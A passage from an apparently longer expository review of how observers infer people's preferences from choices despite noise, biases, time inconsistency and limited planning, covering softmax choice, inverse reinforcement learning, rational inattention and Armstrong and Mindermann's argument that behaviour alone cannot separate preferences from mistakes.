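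Now suppose real drivers use each route a third of the time. An observer with the maximum-entropy model correctly infers that the routes are equally good. An observer with the older model sees drivers take the shared road twice as often as the separate one and infers that they prefer it by ln 2, or about 0.69. Under the soft Bellman equation, the later fork by itself adds 0.69 to the value of the shared road. This addition makes sense if circumstances the observer can't see determine which branch suits a driver that day, because having two branches then helps, but it makes less sense if the variation comes from mistakes.

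### What the data leave open

Even an observer who knows the scale, the discount factor and the effects of every action can't recover a unique reward function. The log-odds of two actions reveal the difference between their long-run values, and different rewards can produce the same difference. Suppose the translator has no last evening and each evening counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. She would behave identically under either of these reward functions:

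| | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Translating when rested | 4 | 2 |
| Sleeping when rested | 0 | −0.2 |
| Translating when tired | 1 | 1 |
| Sleeping when tired | 0 | 1.8 |

The second function adds 1.8 whenever her choice leaves her rested for the next evening, and subtracts 2 whenever she starts an evening rested. A loss of 2 tomorrow counts as 1.8 today, so the changes cancel out and her policy stays the same. But when she is tired, she likes translating more than sleeping under the first function and less than sleeping under the second.

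The difference matters when her circumstances change. Suppose she gets an easier day job and will be rested tomorrow whatever she does tonight. If she is tired this evening, she translates with probability 0.73 under the first function and 0.31 under the second. An observer could fit her past behaviour perfectly and still get this prediction badly wrong.

Without further restrictions, there are infinitely many such reward functions, because the observer can attach a bonus of any size to any state and cancel it in the same way. Analysts usually address this by fixing the reward of one action in every state. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) suggests that an analyst may reasonably assign zero to an outside option, such as no longer reading a serial novel, since a person who stops gets nothing more from it. If the observer assumes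 that sleeping is always worth 0 to the translator, he recovers the first function. Rawat and Rust call such assumptions "far from innocuous", because a wrong one distorts the other rewards without worsening the fit.

A better remedy is to watch the same person in two environments where her actions have sufficiently different effects. This can determine her rewards up to a constant. The translator's new job would serve as the second environment if her rewards stayed the same.

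Rawat and Rust also cite field experiments in which economists estimated a model from a control group and accurately predicted the behaviour of the treatment group. Whether the model's estimated rewards also measure what people want depends on why their choices vary.

### Three readings of one formula

Economists most often attribute the variation to tastes that the observer cannot see. In McFadden's and Rust's models, each option has an extra pay-off that changes between occasions, and the person knows it when she chooses. Anna takes coffee on the mornings when she feels like coffee, so she always makes the right choice. The formula follows exactly if the extra pay-offs are independent draws from the extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that this assumption is restrictive, but it makes the calculations much easier.

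On another reading, the variation consists of mistakes. Anna would be better off with tea every morning but sometimes takes coffee by accident or because she misjudges how much she will enjoy it. Softmax choice then makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) applies the idea to games, where each player chooses noisily and expects the others to do the same.

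People's choices can depend on the mistakes they expect from others, and an observer who overlooks this can misread their preferences. Goeree and colleagues describe a game in which the first player can take $4 and leave $1 for the second, or pass. If she passes, the second player can take $8 and leave her $2, or pass, and so on for a known number of rounds. Perfectly rational players who care only about their own money would stop the game at once, but fewer than 10 per cent of people in experiments do. An observer who assumed perfect play might conclude that those who pass are generous. But if the first player could take $16 in the third round, passing would earn her more on average than taking the $4 whenever the second player had more than a one-in-seven chance of passing too, so a selfish player who expected mistakes that often would also pass.

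The third reading is rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of information against its cost. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, work out what follows when the cost is c for each unit by which a person reduces her uncertainty. This cost is roughly proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions she needs to ask. If she decides optimally what to find out, then

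probability of taking x = P₀(x) × exp(v(x) ÷ c) ÷ sum of P₀(y) × exp(v(y) ÷ c) over every option y.

Here v(x) is the actual pay-off of x on this occasion, and P₀(x) is how often she chooses x, averaged over all the situations she might be in. P₀ depends on her prior beliefs and on the cost of information. If she has no prior reason to distinguish between the options, P₀ is the same for each, and the formula becomes ordinary softmax choice with a scale of 1 ÷ c. Doubling every pay-off then has the same effect as halving the cost of information, because she finds out more when more is at stake.

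The three readings can give identical probabilities but different conclusions about what would help Anna. Suppose she takes tea 73 per cent of the time, tea is worth 2, coffee is worth 1 and the scale is 1. Her employer is thinking of removing the coffee. For the third reading, suppose also that the drinks are new to her and she thinks each is equally likely to be better.

| Why she sometimes takes coffee | Average value with both drinks | Average value with tea only | Effect of removing coffee |
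|---|---|---|---|
| She sometimes feels like coffee | 2.31 | 2.00 | −0.31 |
| She makes mistakes | 1.73 | 2.00 | +0.27 |
| Finding out which is better takes effort | 1.62 | 2.00 | +0.38 |

If her tastes vary, removing the coffee takes away something she sometimes wants. If she sometimes chooses it by mistake, removing it prevents those mistakes. If she makes mistakes because comparing the drinks takes effort, removing it prevents them and also spares her that effort, which is equivalent to a loss of 0.11.

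Choice frequencies alone are a poor guide to whether noise in choices reflects mistakes or unobserved preferences. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) note in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that the same random term can stand for errors in calculating a pay-off or for parts of the pay-off that the modeller left out. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) show in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that, for a fixed set of prior beliefs, choices made when information takes effort to acquire can take the form of any model that adds unobserved tastes to utilities.

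Changing a person's beliefs can help show whether their choices are noisy because information is costly. If information is costly for Anna and she hears that the new coffee is usually excellent, she will take it more often, even on days when the tea is better. If she already knew exactly how good each drink was that day, the news would make no difference.

Duplicate options can also distinguish softmax choice from Matějka and McKay's model. In 1960 Gérard Debreu criticised Luce's theory for its treatment of nearly identical options. A commuter who values a train and a red bus equally takes each half the time. If the company adds an identical blue bus, softmax choice predicts that she will take each of the three a third of the time, so she will take a bus two-thirds of the time instead of half. A real commuter might well keep taking the train half the time and divide the rest between the buses.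 An observer using softmax choice would then infer that she prefers the train to either bus by ln 2. In Matějka and McKay's model, a commuter who knows that the buses are equally good ignores the duplicate and still takes the train half the time.

### When people take the worse option more often

In standard applications of softmax choice, the option a person takes more often has the higher utility. This assumption fails when errors consistently favour one option. Suppose Viktor would be better off with muesli, but cornflakes are at eye level in his shop and he takes them three times in four. His log-odds are ln(0.75 ÷ 0.25) = ln 3 = 1.10, so the observer infers that he prefers cornflakes by 1.10 scaled units.

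With more data, the observer becomes almost certain of the wrong ranking. After 100 purchases, 75 of them cornflakes, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the scaled gap runs from about 0.65 to 1.55. After 10,000 purchases in the same proportion, it runs from 1.05 to 1.14. The observer cannot detect the error from the purchase record, because the model fits it perfectly.

The conclusion that Viktor prefers cornflakes depends on the assumption that the random terms for the two options are independent and follow the same distribution. Goeree and colleagues show how the conclusion can fail without this assumption. Suppose muesli is worth 2 to Viktor and cornflakes 1. He always judges muesli correctly, but three times in four he overrates cornflakes by 2, and the rest of the time he underrates them by 6. His errors average zero, yet he takes cornflakes three times in four. Haile and colleagues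 prove more generally that an analyst who requires only that the random terms be independent, or only that they follow the same distribution, can find terms that produce any choice frequencies from any utilities, as long as every option has some chance of being chosen.

Goeree and colleagues reply that researchers normally impose both conditions, which rule out choosing the worse of two options more than half the time. This is a good defence for an experimenter who sets the pay-offs and can see whether people's choices violate the prediction, but it doesn't help an observer who wants to learn the pay-offs. The observer can't test the two conditions on Viktor's purchases, because he uses those conditions to decide which cereal is better.

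Costly information can also produce the three-in-four pattern, and the observer can sometimes correct for it. Leena, who chooses each morning between driving and the train, moves to a line where trains are late on 32 days out of 100. As on her old line, a punctual train is worth $5 more to her than driving, and a late one is worth $5 less. Suppose each unit of information costs her $5. Matějka and McKay's formula then gives the following pattern over 100 days:

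| | Days | Takes the train | Drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on time | 68 | 65 | 3 |
| Train late | 32 | 24 | 8 |
| All days | 100 | 89 | 11 |

When the train is late, she still takes it three times in four, because trains on this line are usually punctual and checking carefully isn't worth the effort. An observer who applied ordinary softmax choice to those days would conclude that she prefers a late train to driving. If he uses the costly-information formula instead, he takes her log-odds of choosing the train on late days and subtracts her log-odds for all days, which measure her general tendency to take it. Calculated from unrounded probabilities, these are 1.09 and 2.09. The difference is −1, so he correctly infers that a late train is worse for her than driving by one unit of information cost, or $5.

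He can make this correction because he sees days of both kinds and knows why Leena errs. To correct for Viktor's error, he would need to know about the shelf and include its effect in the model. He could learn about it by seeing what Viktor buys when the muesli is at eye level, for example. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that there has been relatively little work on adapting their methods to boundedly rational people.

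The same problem can arise when developers train AI systems on human judgements. People compare two answers to the same question, and a program called a reward model learns to give each answer a score. Developers commonly use the two-option form of softmax choice, in which the gap between two scores predicts how often people pick one answer over the other. Matějka and McKay trace this form to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's work in 1952. If people pick a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one three times in four, a reward model that fits their judgements will score the wrong answer 1.10 higher. It will assign the same gap if three-quarters of people always prefer one answer and the rest always prefer the other, although in that case nobody has made a mistake.

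## Inferring preferences together with biases and limits on planning

An observer can correct for Leena's mistakes about late trains because he knows why she makes them, but often an observer won't know this. A woman who smokes every day may enjoy it, or she may want to quit and keep giving in, and her cigarette purchases will look much the same either way.

Joint inference treats a person's flaw as unknown, along with her preferences. The observer lists several ways her choices might fall short of perfect, pairs each one with every possible preference, and calculates how probable each pair is, given what she did. The method for drivers who overlook ice used the same idea but took the drivers' rewards as known. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that infers preferences and flaws together. They use the example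 of the smoker to warn that a model can predict someone's behaviour well and still be wrong about what she values.

### Plans that people abandon

Evans and colleagues considered two kinds of flaw, false beliefs and time inconsistency. A time-inconsistent person makes plans that she later drops, even though she has learned nothing new. The usual model of this is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward after a delay of d has the weight

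1 ÷ (1 + k × d),

where k sets how steeply she discounts. Suppose k is 1 and the delay is in days. She takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 counts as only $55. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, since 110 ÷ 32 is 3.44 and 100 ÷ 31 is 3.23. When the 30th day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

The translator discounted exponentially, with each evening counting 0.9 times as much as the one before. Someone who discounts like this never reverses her ranking of options just because time passes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, restate a theorem that no other form of discounting has this property. They also note that, according to much behavioural research, hyperbolic discounting describes people better than exponential discounting does.

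Such a person's plans depend on how she expects to rank her options later, which the formula doesn't specify. A naive agent assumes that she will rank them as she does now, while a sophisticated agent predicts her changes of mind and plans around them.

Evans and colleagues illustrate the two types with Alice and Beth, who walk across a grid of streets to find lunch. Both like the vegetarian café best overall, but donuts tempt them when a donut shop is close. Suppose a donut is worth 10 and lunch at the café 24, k is 1, and each step counts as one unit of delay. The donut chain has one shop to the left and another beside the short road to the café.

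| Destination | Steps from the start | Value at the start | Value one step from the roadside branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donuts, left branch | 4 | 2.00 | |
| Donuts, roadside branch | 5 | 1.67 | 5.00 |
| Café by the short road | 8 | 2.67 | 4.80 |
| Café by the long road | 10 | 2.18 | |

Alice is naive. At the start, taking the short road to the café has the highest value for her, so she sets off that way. When she is one step from the roadside branch, donuts are worth 5 to her and the café 4.8, so she goes in for a donut. Her walk is hard to explain by either preference if she plans consistently, because a donut lover would have gone to the closer branch on the left.

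Beth is sophisticated and has the same utilities. She foresees that the short road would end in a donut, which is worth only 1.67 to her at the start, so she takes the long road and reaches the café. If there were no long road, she would go straight to the left branch. If the café were worth more than 25 to her, she could take the short road and trust herself to walk past the donuts.

### Working back from a path

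In the program, an agent consists of five things:

- her beliefs, such as how likely she thinks it is that the noodle shop is open;
- her utility for each restaurant, which the program divides into a part on arrival and a part one step later, so that food can be tempting and then disappointing;
- her type, which is naive, sophisticated or free of discounting;
- the steepness of her discounting, k;
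- her scale, since all the agents make softmax choices.

Each complete set of values describes one possible agent, and the program can calculate how likely that agent would be to take any given path. Bayes' rule then gives

probability of the agent given the path ∝ probability of the path given the agent × prior probability of the agent,

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior probability is how likely the observer thought such an agent was before he saw anything. Evans and colleagues spread it evenly over a limited range for each component.

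To show the arithmetic in a smaller case, suppose an observer of Alice's walk considers only two preferences and two types, and thinks the four combinations equally likely before seeing the walk. The figures in the third column are made up.

| She prefers | Her type | Probability of the path | Probability after the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| The café | Naive | 0.30 | 75% |
| The café | Consistent | 0.02 | 5% |
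| Donuts | Naive | 0.04 | 10% |
| Donuts | Consistent | 0.04 | 10% |

Adding the rows for each preference gives an 80 per cent chance that she prefers the café, even though she ate a donut. The observer has also learned that she is probably naive.

The real program inferred from Alice's path that she was either naive or choosing very noisily. If she was naive, she must have valued the café more than donuts, but not by enough to resist them. With the distances and discounting in the first table, and no noise, the café would have to be worth between 18 and 25. Beth's path narrows the range to 22 to 25, because the café must also be worth the longer walk.

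A false belief could also explain Beth's path. Suppose the noodle shop, which is on the long road, is closed today. She may have wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the café. The program's estimate of how much she likes noodles is therefore tied to its estimate of what she believed about the shop. She probably likes noodles a lot if she was confident the shop was open, but her path is no evidence either way if she knew it was closed.

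In another example, the program was given three trips by one person. She ate twice at the donut chain and once at the café, which she reached by Beth's long road. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts and treats the café trip as noise. The program gave a probability of 0.59 ± 0.05 that she prefers the café. That preference can explain all three trips, since she may have given in to donuts twice, whereas a preference for donuts would give her no reason to take the long road to avoid them. The probability that she prefers the café rose when Evans and colleagues gave very noisy choice a lower prior probability.

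### Human judges

Evans and colleagues compared the program's conclusions with people's, on the assumption that people are good at reading one another's preferences in familiar situations.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw Alice's or Beth's path after two earlier trips that suggested the walker liked the café. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's path and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. The other explanations were that the walker wanted variety, liked a long walk or simply preferred donuts.

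The second experiment left out the earlier trips and let people write their own explanations, 31 for Alice's path and 40 for Beth's. Without evidence that the walker liked the café, people cited false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. One wrote that the walker did not know about the closer donut shop. The program also scored temptation lower, because temptation explains these paths only if the utilities fall within a narrow range. People and the program agreed on the top three of the four kinds of explanation the researchers compared.

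In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three trips and judged which restaurant the walker preferred. The café got 54 per cent of the answers, with a reported margin of 7 points. That range includes an even split, so the result does not show that most people draw the program's conclusion. The margin also looks too small, since the usual formula for a 95 per cent interval gives about 14 points if each person gave one answer. The result is still evidence against the idea that people simply infer that someone prefers whatever they choose most often, because donuts would then have got a clear majority.

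All three experiments test whether the program's inferences match people's, and people could be wrong too. The walkers were drawings, so they had no real preferences to check the inferences against. Evans and colleagues made it a priority to find another standard.

### Planning part of the way

A person can also fail to get what she wants because she doesn't think far enough ahead, like the chess player who looked two moves ahead and missed a flaw that showed on the fourth. Early models of short-sighted planning gave no weight to rewards beyond a fixed number of steps. They work poorly when the only reward comes at the end of a long task, because an agent too far from the reward to consider it has no reason to prefer one action to another.

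Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model a planner who searches for a while, goes to a promising intermediate point and then plans again. The length of each search varies at random, but very short searches are unlikely because they don't help, and very long ones are unlikely because they take too much effort.

One of their tests is a maze with locked doors, keys that each open one door, and three coloured gems. In one run, the agent wants the blue gem and uses its first key on a door that brings it closer. It should have collected two more keys first, and now it can never reach the gem. Methods that assume every agent's goal is within reach cannot explain this run, but the mistake is understandable for an agent that plans only part of the way.

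The observer's program keeps a collection of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. Whenever the agent moves, the program gives more weight to guesses that predicted the move and less to the rest. It extends a plan only when the agent has gone past the end of it, so it never has to solve the whole maze for every goal. This made much larger problems manageable. Evans and colleagues had checked every combination of values on a small grid, while one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' tests has about 10^30 possible states.

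In a pilot study, eight people watched ten runs and judged every few steps which gem the agent wanted. In six of the runs the agent planned badly or failed. The program's estimates correlated at 0.89 with the average human judgement, compared with 0.51 for a program that modelled each action as a softmax choice. The difference shows when an agent walks back the way it came to fetch another key. Under softmax choice, an agent is fairly likely to undo a step by accident, so the return had little effect on the second program's estimate. A planner who goes back for a key has probably made a new plan, and both the people and the first program revised their estimates of its goal.

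The planning program was more accurate than the softmax program largely because it needed less computation. Three-quarters of the way through a run, the planning program ranked the right gem first in 74 per cent of problems. The softmax program did so in 33 per cent, no better than guessing, but it had not finished its calculations. When the researchers gave it the paths in advance, it reached 80 per cent.

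Most of these runs came from simulated agents that planned just as the program assumed. When five people played instead, the program still ranked the right goal first 79 per cent of the time in the maze and 73 per cent in a game of spelling words with blocks. It did worst, at 43 per cent, on agents that judged their progress by a much cruder rule than the program expected.

The program also chose from a short list of goals, three in the maze and five in the word game. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) avoids this limit by describing a person's intention with a small computer program instead of picking it from a list. It also allows for limits on the person's planning, both in ordering tasks and in choosing the movements that carry them out.

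### Computation budgets

Softmax choice makes serious errors rarer than minor ones but does not account for how hard the right answer was to find. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives the example of an agent in a maze with a blue star and an orange star. When both are easy to reach, the agent goes to the orange one. When the orange star takes more searching to find, even though the best route to it is not longer, the agent goes to the blue one. A fixed preference between the stars cannot explain both choices if the agent plans perfectly, but it can if there is a limit on how far the agent looks ahead.

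They call this limit an inference budget. Each agent has its own distribution of budgets, and for every decision

probability of an action = sum over budgets of (probability of the budget × probability of the action with that budget).

The observer looks for the rewards and the distribution that together make the record most probable. This would normally require rerunning the agent's planning for every budget. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using planning methods that improve an answer step by step and can stop at any time, so one long run contains the answers for all the shorter ones.

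Jacob and colleagues first simulated five agents with planning budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps in mazes with five exits, each with its own reward. Their program recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44 per cent of the agents' next moves, compared with 20 per cent for a softmax model. They suggest that the remaining errors came entirely from the inferred rewards, although the agents also chose partly at random, which would limit any prediction. If they are right, the program inferred the agents' budgets more accurately than their rewards. The conditions were ideal, since the agents planned exactly as the program assumed.

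The tests with people provide even less evidence about preferences. One used about 75,000 chess moves, with details of the players and the time allowed. Everyone presumably wanted to win, so the researchers learned how good each position was from millions of other moves and then estimated only the budgets. These rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available for each move, as they should if they measure the amount of thought. The model predicted 44.17 per cent of moves correctly, barely more than the 43.77 per cent predicted by an older model of differences between players.

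In the other test, pairs of people played 948 games in which a speaker described one of three colours and a listener had to pick it out. The budget was the number of times a player reasoned about what the other would think. The weakest pairs seemed to use words literally, and stronger pairs sometimes reasoned a step further. Here too, the new model predicted the colour about as well as one that ignored such reasoning.

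### Foresight that changes from moment to moment

A person may plan far ahead on an empty road but hardly at all when a car is close. Earlier programs mostly used a single planning depth for each person, or one for everyone. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, let the planning depth change with the situation.

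Their program learns one reward function and several policies. Each policy adds up the rewards over a different number of steps and uses a rough estimate of later rewards. Another part of the program, the router, weights the policies according to the situation. To learn the reward, the program compares people's actions with those of its own policies and raises the reward of actions that are more typical of people. It fits the router after the policies have stopped changing.

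The data come from two computer games. In one, 52 people crossed a road among moving cars within 30 seconds. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a motorway. Kim and colleagues tested each program on rounds left out of its training data.

| Program | Actions predicted, crossing | Actions predicted, motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, planning without a limit | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
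| Depth fixed within each round | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Limiting the planning depth improved predictions, and letting it vary between people improved them further, so the field seems to have moved beyond assuming a single depth for everyone. But a program that only copied people's actions predicted them better than any program that inferred a reward and used it to make predictions. As with the taxi drivers, good predictions don't show that the inferred rewards are what people wanted.

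The inferred rewards distinguished what participants wanted from what they did. In the crossing game, the inferred reward was higher for walking forward than for standing still in all ten combinations of road position and distance to the nearest car, but participants stood still more often than they walked in six of them. On this account, they wanted to get across but waited because they foresaw what might happen.

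Yet the more realistic model of planning hardly changed the inferred rewards. Their correlation with the standard method's rewards was about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 on the motorway. The correlation between two runs of the new program was only slightly higher, at about 0.80 and 0.87. The agreement between the two methods may mean that the rewards don't depend much on how far people plan, or that both methods make the same mistakes.

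Kim and colleagues also tested whether the inferred depth was related to people's traits. Depth varied less in people who reported more anxiety (a correlation of −0.30), but this link was weaker and could have been due to chance once the researchers allowed for how well people had played. Impulsive people adjusted their depth near cars more strongly in both games, but the effect was clear only in the motorway game, where repeated runs of the program gave inconsistent estimates of that adjustment.

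### What choices reveal about a change of mind

The programs described so far assume particular forms of bias. Economists have asked what can be learned about time inconsistency with much weaker assumptions. This is difficult because behaviour alone doesn't show that someone abandoned a plan. If Alice tells nobody that she was going to the café, the record contains only her walk and the donut.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, show which patterns of choice rule out a naive or a sophisticated agent when the observer never sees her plans. They assume only that the agent has one ranking when she makes her first choice and possibly another when she makes her second, and that neither ranking changes from day to day.

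Suppose Priya picks one of two streets for lunch and then picks a place on it. Each street has a salad bar, a soup shop and a donut shop. The donut shop on South Street is closed on Monday, and the one on North Street is closed on Tuesday. She eats salad on both days, so what we can infer about her preferences and biases depends on which street she takes.

| Monday (no donuts on South Street) | Tuesday (no donuts on North Street) | Naive? | Sophisticated? |
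|---|---|---|---|
| South Street | North Street | No | Yes |
| North Street | South Street | Yes | No |

In the first row she goes each day to the street without donuts. A sophisticated person would do this if she wanted salad but knew she would give in to donuts wherever they were sold. A naive person would not, because going to South Street on Monday would mean that she preferred the meal she planned to eat there to everything on North Street. On Tuesday South Street still sold that meal and North Street sold less than before, so she would have gone to South Street again.

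In the second row, she goes each day to the street that has donuts and then eats salad. A naive person might do this by setting out for donuts both times and changing her mind. A sophisticated person would know that she would eat salad on either street, so choosing North Street on Monday would mean that she prefers the salad there, while choosing South Street on Tuesday would mean that she prefers the salad on South Street.

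Both conclusions require at least two days. They also assume that only the street and the meal matter to her. If she hates the smell of donuts, the first row shows nothing about her self-control.

Surveys often record only one choice per person in each period. In 2021 Laura Blow, Martin Browning and Ian Crawford proposed a test for such data, based on a simpler relative of hyperbolic discounting that reduces the weight of everything after the present by one extra factor. The test is meant to check whether a slight change in a person's spending would make her better off. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that it is too lenient. For some prices, any spending passes. They also construct a shopper whose spending passes with a particular set of preferences, even though any small change would make her better off under those preferences. Estimates of impatience from the test can be wrong for the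 same reason.

A more serious problem arises even if the observer knows that the person is naive, exactly how she discounts, and how noisy her choices are. Skalse and Abate describe a person who can buy a gym membership or go home. If she buys it, she can exercise or go home, and if she exercises, she enjoys the benefits afterwards. If she discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, either of these reward functions would make her behave in the same way. The first is Skalse and Abate's.

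| | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Going home | 0 | 0 |

Under the first function, the whole plan looks worth −1 − 16 ÷ 2 + 30 ÷ 3 = 1 to her at the start, so she tends to buy the membership. Once she has it, exercising looks worth −16 + 30 ÷ 2 = −1, so she tends to go home. Under the second function, she likes owning a membership and gets nothing from exercise, so buying is also worth 1 to her and exercising −1. With softmax choice and a scale of 1, she buys the membership 73 per cent of the time under either function, and once she has it, she exercises 27 per cent of the time.

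A friend who wants to help her needs to know which reward function is hers. Without discounting, exercise and its benefits together are worth 14 under the first function and −1 under the second, so he should push her to go if the first is correct and leave her alone if the second is. He cannot find out which is correct by observing more visits. If she instead discounted exponentially at a known rate, every reward function that fitted her behaviour would imply the same best policy for her in that setting.

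Skalse and Abate prove that this happens beyond the gym example, in nearly every problem of limited length, if the person and the helper give different weights to a reward one step away. Their result also covers short planning, which they treat as discounting that gives full weight to the next few steps and none to later ones.

The proof concerns one environment, and, as with the translator, a different one can help tell the two functions apart. If the gym-goer were offered a pill with all the benefits of exercise, she would almost always take it under the first function but only half the time under the second. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that sufficiently different environments allow predictions about new ones even when some rewards remain unknown. This may or may not hold for people who change their minds in this way.

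### Who chooses the list of flaws

Joint inference can find only the flaws that the modeller has included. If Alice stopped at the donut shop because she saw a friend inside, Evans and colleagues' program would still attribute her walk to temptation, a false belief, a taste for donuts or noise. The program also omits the desire for variety, which was one of the explanations people offered and could easily lead someone to eat donuts twice and salad once.

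What the observer infers from Alice's walk depends on which kinds of planning he considers and how likely he thinks each one is. When he considered naive and consistent planning equally likely beforehand, the chance that she prefers the café was 80 per cent. If he thinks only one person in ten is naive, the chance falls to 55 per cent. If he doesn't consider naive planning at all, it falls to 33 per cent, and he concludes that she probably prefers donuts.

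A defender of joint inference can reply that every observer has to make this choice. The list for an observer who uses softmax choice contains only random noise, and the list for one who assumes perfect choice is empty. Joint inference at least makes the list explicit and allows more than one explanation to remain possible. In the second experiment with human judges, few of the explanations people wrote fell outside the researchers' four categories. This supports the list for a simple lunchtime walk, but the researchers sorted the explanations themselves, and the result shows which explanations people think of rather than what drives their behaviour.

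Listing more flaws doesn't fully solve the problem, because each added flaw is another way to explain the same behaviour. Better prediction doesn't show that the added flaws belong on the list either, since different explanations can fit identical behaviour, as with the two gym-goers. The problem becomes much worse without some restriction on the possible flaws.

The modeller also decides what counts as a flaw. In the program's output, "prefers the café" means that the café has the higher utility before discounting. Alice ranks donuts first when she is one step from the donut shop. It may well be right to call that ranking a temptation and her earlier ranking her preference, and many people would say the same of themselves, but Evans and colleagues built that judgement into the model before giving it any data on her movements.

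## Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes

An observer could allow for every way in which a person's wants might lead to her actions, instead of choosing a list of possible flaws. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that such an observer cannot rule out any account of what she wants, even if he knows what she would do in every situation. They also argue that favouring simple explanations will not help him.

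### Planners and rewards

In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, a person consists of a reward function, with rewards between −1 and 1, and a planner. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all her skill, biases and limits. If R is her reward function, p her planner and π her policy, then

p(R) = π.

The observer knows the policy π and wants to find the planner p and the reward function R. A pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p maps R to π.

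To make the observer's task as easy as possible, the model assumes that he knows how every action changes the agent's situation. He also knows her whole policy, including what she would do in states she will never reach. He can already predict everything she does, so watching her for longer would teach him nothing.

The translator from earlier has two states and two actions, which allow four policies. Hers is to translate when rested and sleep when tired. Every reward function is compatible with this policy, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that outputs her policy regardless of its input.

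That planner may seem like a cheat because its output doesn't depend on what she wants, but many other planners also produce her policy. Suppose each reward is either 0 or 1, which gives 16 possible reward functions. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward function, so there are 4^16, or about 4.3 billion, possible planners. For any given reward function, exactly a quarter of them produce the translator's policy. If the observer thinks all planners are equally likely, whatever her rewards, then learning her policy doesn't change the probability he gives to any reward function.

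When the observer knew how the translator planned, he could tell some reward functions apart by watching her in a second environment. Without that knowledge, this no longer works, because her planner may treat the new environment differently. Armstrong and Mindermann compare inferring a reward function from behaviour to deriving an "ought" from an "is", which David Hume argued nobody can do without a further assumption.

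### Three pairs that fit any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs, which an observer can construct for any policy without understanding the person at all. The table shows these pairs for the translator. It also shows a sensible pair, whose rewards are her original ones divided by four, and the reverse of that sensible pair.

| Planner | Translating when rested | Sleeping when rested | Translating when tired | Sleeping when tired |
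|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible: plans ahead for the highest total | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Indifferent: outputs her policy whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy: takes the highest reward now | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest reward now | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Reversed: plans ahead for the lowest total | −1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |

The greedy pair assigns a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. When she is rested, translating has a reward of 1 and sleeping has 0, so the greedy planner translates. When she is tired, the rewards are swapped, so it sleeps. The anti-greedy planner produces the same behaviour by choosing −1 over 0 each time.

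All five pairs predict the same behaviour every evening, but what a friend should do for her depends heavily on which pair is correct. Under the sensible pair, a tonic that left her rested without sleep would help her, because she could then translate every evening. Under the indifferent pair, nothing he does matters to her. Under the greedy pair, she already gets the highest possible reward every evening, so she needs no help. Under the anti-greedy pair, she always gets the lowest possible reward, so he should try to make her do the opposite of whatever she is about to do.

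### How badly a helper could do

The regret of a policy is the reward it fails to collect:

regret = expected total reward of the best policy − expected total reward of this policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents that see a corrupted version of their rewards. Whatever policy a helper follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

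We can see where the half comes from by considering a single choice. A helper must choose one of two actions for the translator, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to her. His largest possible regret is 2, which occurs when he takes an action worth −1 and the other was worth 1. If he picks one action outright, he risks a regret of 2, but if he tosses a fair coin, his expected regret is at most 1, half the maximum. No other way of choosing lowers this limit.

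The theorem describes the worst case but doesn't show that it is likely. An observer who has good reason to think some reward functions are more plausible than others can expect to do better. The observer therefore needs such a reason, and simplicity is the obvious candidate.

### Why simplicity does not help

Countless theories fit any set of observations. The theory that the sun will stop rising next Tuesday fits every sunrise so far, but it is more complex than the theory that the sun will keep rising, because it needs an extra clause about Tuesday. "No free lunch" theorems show that no method of learning works without assumptions, and the usual assumption is that simpler theories are more probable. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this assumption is not enough to separate preferences from mistakes.

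They measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a million zeros is long but simple, because a short program can print it. The argument then has two steps:

1. A program that outputs a compatible pair needs only one more short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", to output the policy. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
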